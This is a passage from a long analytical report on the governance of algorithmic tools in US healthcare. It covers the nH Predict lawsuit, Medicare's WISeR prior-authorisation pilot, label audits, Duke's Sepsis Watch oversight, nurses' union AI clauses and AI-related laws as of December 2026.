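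UnitedHealth says that it did not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It says the tool was a guide to help caregivers and families plan, and that decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the policy. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge also excused the families from first exhausting Medicare's appeal process. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

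### What the appeal figures can prove

A Medicare Advantage patient in a nursing facility gets written notice at least two days before coverage ends and can ask an independent organisation for a fast review. The lawsuit alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The complaint presents the first figure as the tool's error rate, but it can't be, because it covers only the decisions that patients appealed.

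Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and v the share of appeals that they win. The share of denials that were wrong is a × v if every unappealed denial was correct, and a × v + (1 − a) if every unappealed denial was wrong. With the alleged figures, the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably well below 90%, but these figures don't show how far below.

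HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before it covers a treatment, at 19 insurers in June 2024. The report does not test nH Predict, because it covers decisions about whether patients could enter a nursing facility, and the tool estimated how long they would stay. NaviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of those, compared with 11% where insurers processed requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Across all the insurers, patients or their providers appealed 18% of denials. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

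Out of 1,000 requests, naviHealth would therefore deny 140. At the overall rate, patients would appeal about 25 of those and win 24. By the formula, at least 17.5% of denials are wrong. Some denials may have been reversed because of documents that the first reviewer never saw, but those patients still qualified for the care. The inspector general also found that reviewers denied 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else.

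NaviHealth denied other kinds of post-hospital care far more often. Its denial rates were 73% for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A long-term acute care stay costs Medicare $43,000 on average, so an insurer has more reason to scrutinize each request. UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-hospital care rose significantly while it was automating its reviews. One of its committees approved an "auto authorization model" after learning that it led to faster reviews and more denials.

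### The case for automated review

Insurers and officials have a reasonable case for reviewing some care in advance. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which gives providers a reason to supply more. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) opposes Medicare's new programme but accepts that Americans receive a great deal of care that does them little good, and cites estimates that this care costs over $100 billion a year. Unneeded injections and operations also carry risks, so refusing one can protect a patient.

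Software might make review faster. KFF counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2024. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 4,400 full-time reviewers. A program that immediately approved the obvious cases would free reviewers for the difficult ones and spare most patients the wait. The program could also be set to refuse obvious cases, and most of the dispute is about these automatic refusals.

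Automated review could also be more consistent. In the inspector general's sample, insurers' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Differences between their members may explain some of that, but a patient's chance of admission almost certainly depended partly on their insurer. Software that applied the same published rule to everyone would narrow the range, but it would also repeat any mistake in the rule for every patient. naviHealth, which handled the most requests, had a higher denial rate than its competitors and lost nearly all its appeals.

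### WISeR, Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare had rarely required doctors to ask permission before providing treatment. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year test called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including epidural steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS justifies the test by citing an estimate that waste accounts for a quarter of American health spending.

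A provider sends the request and the patient's records to the private company assigned to their state. The company uses AI to check whether the request meets Medicare's coverage rules, and a clinician must review every refusal before it goes out. The company is supposed to answer within 72 hours. After a refusal, the provider can resubmit the request with more evidence. A formal appeal is harder because the provider must first perform the service and submit a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). To appeal, the doctor must therefore treat the patient without knowing whether Medicare will pay, which a small clinic may not be able to afford.

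The companies earn a share of the money Medicare does not spend. They get nothing for a refusal that a provider overturns on appeal, and CMS cuts their pay if they score badly on quality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and found that a low score reduces payment by only 5 to 10%.

An invented example tests whether that is enough. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal and makes 100 correct refusals and 100 wrong ones. The correct ones alone would earn it $10,000. If providers overturn 17 of the wrong ones, based on the nursing-facility figures (18% appealed and 95% of appeals reversed), the company is paid for 183 refusals, or $18,300. The full 10% penalty reduces that to $16,470, still 65% more than it would have earned from the correct refusals alone. The example leaves out resubmissions, and CMS can also withhold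 payment or end a contract, so the company would be taking a risk, but the penalty alone would not stop it. DLA Piper recalls that earlier Medicare audits paid by results led to so many denials that appeals piled up.

### The first months of WISeR

In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson (2026) describes letters, dated from January to March, that CMS sent to four of the six companies it had hired.

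| Company | State | Problem CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter | Arizona | Had sent no decision letters | Blamed a late start and technical faults, and said it had met deadlines as of 28 February |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denial | None in the released records |
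| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Ohio providers nevertheless described long waits in a March feedback form. One had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number, and another had watched three patients cry at the bedside while they waited for an answer about spinal procedures. One request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days.

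Patients elsewhere made extra trips. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) includes an interview with Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for spinal injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he needed approval, and he had to go home and come back about a month later. The clinic then asked him to make a third visit to fill in a form about how he felt, and he has not gone.

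Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the broadest figures, which come from an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State. The hospitals reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals have a financial interest here because they lose money when Medicare refuses their claims, but delays were also widespread according to CMS's own letters. So far the pilot is evidence against the promise of speed, at least for a system that CMS launched six months after announcing it, though Zyter's reported recovery suggests that some of the delay was temporary.

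It is harder to say whether WISeR has cut waste. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it thought they were prone to misuse, so a high refusal rate could mean that the programme was working, or that the companies were refusing good requests in order to make money. Independent clinicians could settle the question by reviewing a random sample of refusals without knowing the outcome. Hanson notes that the letters are not proof that any patient lost necessary care.

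Medicare's WISeR model is likely to save little at first. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, a KFF analysis reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the services chosen for the model, and that most of the growth in spending came from rising prices. Prior authorisation can reduce how often doctors use a product but has no direct effect on its price.

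In May 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain Medicare claims to the companies, and that CMS should have sent it to Congress first. In June a House committee approved a bill to bar federal money for the programme, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026. A planning document from June 2025 lists services CMS might add in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances.

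## Remedies and the evidence for them

Congress could end WISeR by refusing to fund it. Most hospital tools can't be ended by a single decision, so people who want to govern them have proposed remedies at every stage, from the choice of a label to the laws that apply once a patient complains.

### Auditing the label

A label audit checks whether the quantity a model predicts is a fair stand-in for what the hospital cares about. The auditors need the model's scores, a second measure of what the hospital cares about, and a record of each patient's group, but they do not need to see inside the model.

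Suppose a hospital wants to send nurses to visit the discharged patients who are most likely to get worse at home, and a vendor offers a model that predicts who will return to the same hospital within 30 days. Before anyone opens the dataset, the auditors should name the construct in words that a nurse and a patient would both accept, such as "getting worse at home in the month after discharge". This should come first because developers who start from the data tend to settle for what it contains, as most of the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed did.

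The auditors then list the labels they could use and the patients each would miss.

| Candidate label | Patients it misses |
|---|---|
| Return to this hospital within 30 days | People who go to a hospital nearer home |
| Return to any hospital within 30 days | People who get worse but stay at home, including those who die there |
| The patient's own report, by phone, after two weeks | People who do not answer or do not share a language with the caller |

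Next they compare how often patients in different groups got worse at the same risk score. In this invented case, the hospital takes patients to whom the model gave a 10–20% risk and phones 200 who live in the city and 200 who live more than an hour away. It finds that 36 of the city patients (18%) got worse, compared with 60 of the distant patients (30%). Many of the distant patients had gone back to a hospital nearer home, and the vendor's label counted them as not having got worse.

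The gap is 12 percentage points, and the auditors have to check that it is not chance. With n patients in each group and shares p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gap is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 200 calls per group, the standard error is 4.2 points, so the true gap probably lies between about 4 and 20 points. With 50 calls per group, the range would run from −5 to 29, and the hospital could not rule out that the two groups fared equally. Making 400 calls of ten minutes each takes about 67 hours, much less staff time than a programme of home visits.

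Finally, the hospital chooses a label and records the decision. It might choose return to any hospital, since 400 phone calls are too few to train a model on, and repeat the calls each year as a check. The record should list the rejected labels, the reasons, the people who decided and a date for reviewing the choice. A nurse or patient who objects later can then find out what the hospital decided and whom to ask about it.

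The audit gives hospitals some say over a choice that vendors usually make for them. The best evidence for it is Obermeyer and colleagues' work on the care-management model, in which a new label removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients on one measure. That figure was calculated from past records, so it does not measure how many patients would have received more care.

An audit can also expose a bad label without supplying a better one. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, ask for a legitimate link between the label and the clinical problem, but they note that experts may not agree on how to define some outcomes, such as long-term benefit. The second measure has its own errors. If the sickest distant patients are the ones who don't answer the phone, the calls will understate the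 gap. Someone also has to think of comparing patients by distance. An audit by race and sex alone might have found nothing wrong, but a nurse who arranges discharges would probably have known where the distant patients go.

### Who defines the problem

Involving nurses early can give a hospital that kind of knowledge before it buys anything. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says that some AI companies employ physicians but no nurses. He wants a hospital redesigning emergency triage to include a nurse who works in triage and one who specialises in computer systems. The specialist knows how an alert moves through the record, and the triage nurse knows what happens when it arrives during an assessment.

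The most ambitious attempt to give staff a say over AI is a 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). A joint group spent more than 150 hours on AI. The agreement sets up a national task force of five union and five management members. It also asks Kaiser's roughly 3,500 existing unit teams, which are regular meetings of frontline staff and managers, to suggest problems that technology might solve. In a preamble, both sides commit to AI that will "complement clinical judgment and professional practice" and to telling staff about new monitoring technology.

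Critics of such schemes say that participation can be token, with people consulted after the important decisions or given no power to change them. This was the central issue in the Kaiser talks. The unions wanted a part in defining the problem and comparing possible solutions. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because some plans were confidential and many parts of Kaiser make their own technology decisions. The agreement left the task force to work out the process for early involvement, and the task force can only make recommendations. Those recommendations will carry more weight if the executives who control technology spending sit on it. That is the intent of the agreement, but Kochan and colleagues still list it among the things to secure.

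Their account is sympathetic, and Kochan has a stake in the outcome, having presented a framework for involving workers in AI to both sides before the talks. The agreement also doesn't cover the 25,000 Kaiser nurses for whom the California Nurses Association bargains separately, including 1,000 in the call centres where nurses complain of timed calls. According to The Markup (2026), those nurses struck against AI for a day in March and began negotiating a new contract in July. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) describes workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic shaping AI investments and the design of tools, so Kaiser can consult some staff closely while others go on strike.

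Patients have no seat on Kaiser's task force. They are harder to involve than staff, because they may be ill, nobody pays them to attend, and one or two people cannot represent everyone a hospital treats. But they can influence a tool without joining a committee. The knee researchers, for example, trained their network on patients' own reports of pain. A hospital could also ask a few hundred patients how many needless blood tests they would accept to catch one case of sepsis. Their answers would bear directly on where to set the threshold, and they would need no technical knowledge to respond.

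None of this shows that patients do better when nurses or patients help design a tool. To find out, researchers would need to compare hospitals that involved them with similar hospitals that did not. Until then, a reasonable test of whether participation is token is whether it changed anything.

### Duke's fact sheet, committee and off switch

Sepsis Watch passes that test. Duke first gave the tool to a small group of rapid response nurses. After a month, their feedback went to a governance committee, which made a few changes to the workflow. The committee met monthly during the pilot and included leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine, information technology and the team that built the tool.

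Sendak and colleagues also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet for clinical staff, based partly on prescription drug labels. It warns staff not to use the model in intensive care without further testing, and not to treat its output as a diagnosis. It also lists reasons to stop using the model, including that "clinical staff raise concerns about how the model is being used" and that the model's performance gets worse as the data or the patients change.

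The line about concerns gives nurses and physicians a recognised ground for asking the hospital to stop. It does not set how many concerns are enough or who must act on them. The usefulness of such a sheet also depends on which figures it contains. Duke's lists C statistics of 0.88 and 0.94, which look excellent, but only one red card in five was correct at the working threshold. A nurse about to phone a senior doctor needs the one-in-five figure more than the C statistics.

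The Duke team registered a trial in advance, set targets for improvement and held "candid conversations about turning off the system" if the tool missed them. A board described as "external" oversaw safety and effectiveness, but its members included leading clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer, so it may not have been fully independent of the hospital. Sendak and colleagues mention no patient on the board or the committee.

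A committee can notice a failing model sooner when it has more alerts to count. Suppose 20% of alerts are normally correct. In a hospital with 100 alerts a month, the committee expects 20 correct ones, give or take 4 (one standard deviation, √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8)). If the model deteriorates until only 12% are correct, a typical month has 12, which is two standard deviations low and should prompt questions. In a hospital with 25 alerts a month, the committee expects 5, give or take 2, and the same deterioration reduces that to 3, only one standard deviation low. It would need about four months of data for equally strong evidence. Missed cases are harder to count, because somebody has to search the charts of patients the model did not flag.

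Duke had the resources to do this. The project took two and a half years, and the team held weekly calls for six months to work out how to connect the tool to the hospital's $700 million record system. Projects there usually pass to other departments after a year, but the team stayed responsible for maintaining this one. The tool ran 99.34% of the time during the six-month pilot, so nurses had to manage without it for about 29 hours. A small hospital that buys its tools from a record vendor would struggle to copy most of these arrangements, though it could copy the fact sheet and the stopping rule.

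There is little evidence that such governance helps patients. Duke's trial had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the committee from that of the model or the nurses' phone calls. McCradden and colleagues argue that hospitals should stop trying to separate them. They compare a model to a drug, which helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients. They argue that a trial should test the tool together with the staff, training and monitoring around it, as one "intervention ensemble".

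McCradden and colleagues illustrate the gap between accuracy and benefit to patients with IDx-DR, software that screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Before testing it, its developers set minimum targets of 75% for sensitivity (the share of people with the damage it detects) and 77.5% for specificity (the share of people without the damage it correctly clears). Eye specialists had reached sensitivities of 33% to 73% under similar conditions. The trial behind the software's approval tested its accuracy, not whether patients saw a specialist sooner or kept more of their sight. McCradden and colleagues also cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials failed to outperform usual care.

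### How many hospitals check their models

Few hospitals publish the results of their checks, so the national figures come from surveys. In the government brief by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 said they evaluated it for bias. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports lower figures from a 2023 survey. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias on data from their own health system.

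The two studies cover different years and may count different things, so they do not show that checking became much more common. Testing on local data is more demanding but also more useful, because the right threshold for Epic's sepsis model varied so much between hospitals. Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. Patients at poorer hospitals are therefore more likely to have their care shaped by a tool that nobody has tested on people like them.

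Neither survey shows how good the checks were. A hospital that compares a model's predictions with its label, by race, can truthfully report that it evaluates for bias, although the care-management model would have passed this check. A more useful survey would ask hospitals which label they used, which groups they compared, and which model they last changed or switched off as a result.

### What nurses' unions have won

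Nurses can also bargain for a say in these tools. *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* (Healthcare Brew, 2024) reports a 2024 National Nurses United survey of 2,300 members, in which 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI and 29% said they could not correct computer-generated entries about patients' wounds or pain. These nurses had lost some control over the record as well as over their own decisions, and the entries they could not correct can become labels for later models.

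The clauses that unions have won since then differ greatly in strength. The strongest is in the 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, which, according to the union, stops the hospital from using AI without union approval. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* reports that contracts at 17 HCA hospitals that year gave nurses "a say in the implementation of new technology", which could mean a vote or only a meeting. Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), describes a contract at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital that lets nurses review AI before the hospital introduces it, a first for a nurses' union in the state.

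Fortune (2026) reports that NYSNA's tentative 2026 deal with NewYork-Presbyterian, which covered more than 4,000 nurses, included its first safeguards on AI. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leadership, the terms NYSNA had agreed let a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation use clinical judgement, but do not stop the hospital from using AI to eliminate nursing jobs. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reports that in June the Michigan Nurses Association announced a tentative contract at Munson with "guardrails around AI and technology".

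The most recent example is the contract that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified on 26 October 2026. It covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners until October 2029 and contains the hospital's first agreement on AI. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the union sees the AI agreement as a way to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. The union won the contract 11 days after 99% of voting members authorised a strike. This fits Kochan and colleagues' conclusion at Kaiser that workers need leverage as well as formal structures to be heard.

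A staffing ratio sets a minimum number of nurses that no software can lower. In the earlier example of a ward with 24 patients, the acuity score called for five nurses but the work needed six. If the contract required one nurse for every four patients, the hospital would have to provide six regardless of the score. Anyone can check compliance by counting the nurses and patients on the ward. But a fixed ratio treats a quiet ward and a frantic one alike, which acuity scores were meant to avoid.

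Protecting clinical judgement is harder to write into an enforceable contract. A useful clause would have to specify whether a nurse may skip a test that an alert calls for, or only object and wait for a physician. It would also have to bar discipline for an override that turns out badly, unless the nurse was careless, and name who decides when the two sides disagree. The union's summary covers none of these points, so it is too early to judge how much authority the nurses at Allegheny General have gained.

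### Whether the clauses can be enforced

A nurse who thinks a hospital has broken the contract files a grievance, a formal complaint that can end with a ruling by an independent arbitrator. This process can work for staffing clauses. The contracts that Montefiore and Mount Sinai nurses won in 2023 provided for fast arbitration of staffing disputes and possible payments to nurses when a hospital is understaffed, according to NYSNA. In July 2026 a court upheld a $275,000 award over understaffing at NewYork-Presbyterian (Human Resources Director, *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian*, 2026).

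The first prominent test of an AI clause has gone less well for nurses. Montefiore's 2026 contract, won after a 41-day strike, says that if AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care, the hospital must meet the union to discuss ways to avoid the impact. It also bars Montefiore from requiring AI that overrides reasonable clinical decision-making. On 28 May, about three months after the strike ended, the hospital sent 45-day layoff notices to the 12 utilisation review nurses whose work it was moving to Datavant. The union filed a grievance because the hospital had not met with it first.

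The hospital says the clause may not apply. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) reports that executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses. Ajita Mathew, a nurse at the hospital, told the Bronx Times, in *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026), that managers had denied Datavant was AI and had described someone "clicking the needed clinicals" and sending them to the insurer. She could not tell whether a nurse or a machine would do the clicking.

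The nurses have since filed a second grievance because they suspect that managers are doing some of the work. If they are right, the hospital has moved union work to managers, and a clause about AI is poorly suited to stopping that. No ruling on either grievance had been reported by early December.

The case exposes a weakness that other unions could fix in their next contracts. Montefiore's duty to meet depends on whether the software counts as AI, and the hospital and its vendor hold the information needed to settle that. A clause covering any software or contractor that takes over nurses' tasks would not need the definition. Nor would a rule about the outcome, such as the one Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, proposes in NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), that the hospital "keep a licensed nurse on the final review". Hospitals can fairly object that very broad clauses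 could force them to negotiate over every software update. Most American nurses do not belong to a union, so these contracts would not protect them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws could extend similar protections to staff and patients who have no contract to rely on. The main ones are at very different stages.

| Rule | Who gains | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on discrimination by clinical decision tools | Patients, who can complain to the health department | Hospitals' duties began in May 2025, but federal policy has since turned against race-based remedies |
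| US rule making record vendors disclose facts about their models | Hospitals and clinicians | In its last weeks |
| State laws on automated insurance denials | Patients and their physicians | In force in California since January 2025, with similar laws in Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas |
| State laws on telling patients about AI | Patients | In force in California since January 2025 and Texas since January 2026 |
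| California bill AB 2575, on overrides | Nurses, physicians and other care staff | Still before lawmakers in July 2026 |
| EU duty of human oversight | Clinicians who use the tool | Not yet binding for AI in medical devices |

The discrimination rule, issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This works well for the old kidney equations, which included race explicitly, but poorly for the care-management model, which left it out. A hospital searching for tools with race as an input would have missed that model. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied, but the hospital would have had no specific duty to look. Vigorous enforcement also seems unlikely after the department's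 July 2026 pledge not to "sort people by race".

Once the disclosure rule ends, a hospital could still refuse to buy a tool without a sheet like Duke's that includes the label and the reasons for choosing it. But most of the small hospitals that do the least local testing lack the bargaining power to insist on this.

California's law on denials lets only a physician or another qualified clinician refuse care as medically unnecessary. It also requires an insurer's software to consider the patient's own medical history and not rely only on data about groups. These requirements closely match the complaint against nH Predict, but state laws of this kind generally cannot regulate Medicare Advantage plans, which follow federal rules. Since 2024, those rules have required decisions based on the individual patient's circumstances, but the lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns earlier denials.

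These laws require a clinician to make the decision, but the harder problem is telling whether the clinician reviewed the case or only signed off. WISeR requires a clinician to review every refusal, and CMS still found questionable patterns of denial at one of its contractors. A legislature could require insurers to publish how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the software. If a reviewer almost never disagrees, the software may be excellent, or the reviewer may be approving its decisions without checking them.

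The notice laws give patients less than their titles suggest. California's law covers messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written, unless a licensed clinician has read them first. An opioid risk score is not such a message, so the law would not have helped Kathryn, the woman whose dogs' prescriptions probably raised her score. Texas's broader law requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, but a patient could receive a general notice that a clinic uses AI without learning that a particular score had led to a refusal.

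The California bill comes closest to what the unions want. According to *AB 2575* (2026), an April 2026 analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, health care organisations would have to give certain information about a tool to anyone who uses it or sees its output. Employers could not retaliate against care workers for overriding the tool, or asking to, based on their professional judgement. This would protect a nurse like Melissa Beebe, who feared discipline if she dismissed a sepsis alert and was wrong. It would do less about the time it takes to find a physician to approve the override.

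In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that a person can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, support and authority. The authority requirement goes further than American law, because a hospital could not meet it by choosing a nurse who needs a doctor's permission to disagree with the system. It is not yet clear how strictly regulators will interpret "authority". These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

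### When overriding makes care worse

Most of these remedies protect a clinician's right to disagree with a model. The strongest objection to them is that the model's output is sometimes better than the clinician's judgment, and overriding it in those cases makes care worse.

When a nurse and a model disagree on a yes-or-no decision, one of them is right, so the nurse's overrides raise accuracy only if the nurse is right in more than half of them. This can happen even when the model is more accurate overall. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients and a nurse working alone would be right for 80%. The nurse overrides the model for only 5% of patients, after seeing something the model could not, such as a dialysis catheter. If the nurse is right in 70% of those cases, accuracy rises by 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 2 percentage points. If the nurse is right in only 40% of them, accuracy falls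 by 1 point.

The test changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. On the invented ward, the loosest threshold treats one caught case of sepsis as worth 19 false alerts. Suppose nurses dismiss 100 alerts at that threshold. If 3 of those patients have sepsis, the dismissals prevent 97 units of harm from needless tests and cause 57 from missed cases, so they help. If 8 have sepsis, the dismissals prevent 92 units and cause 152, so they do more harm than good. The harms are equal when 5 have sepsis. Nurses who dismiss alerts therefore have to be right about 95% of the time, while nurses who call for treatment that the model did not suggest need to be right only about 5% of the time.

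This gives unions and hospitals a reason to treat the two kinds of override differently. A right to raise the alarm without the model's support carries little risk and may catch patients the model missed. A right to dismiss an alert without a physician is riskier, so a hospital could reasonably ask for evidence before granting it. That evidence would come from following up a random sample of dismissed alerts, including those where nothing went wrong. Nurses would have good reason to distrust such a study if managers ran it, so a joint body like Kaiser's task force might be better placed to run it, with the nurses' names removed.

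The objection applies to Montefiore's ban on AI that overrides "reasonable" clinical decision-making, but not to clauses about staffing ratios, notice of layoffs or a say in purchasing, which don't require nurses to outperform a model at diagnosis. If a model clearly outperforms nurses or physicians at some task, a hospital could argue that rejecting its advice is no longer reasonable. An arbitrator would then have to decide whether "reasonable" refers to the care a good clinician gives or to the best result available.
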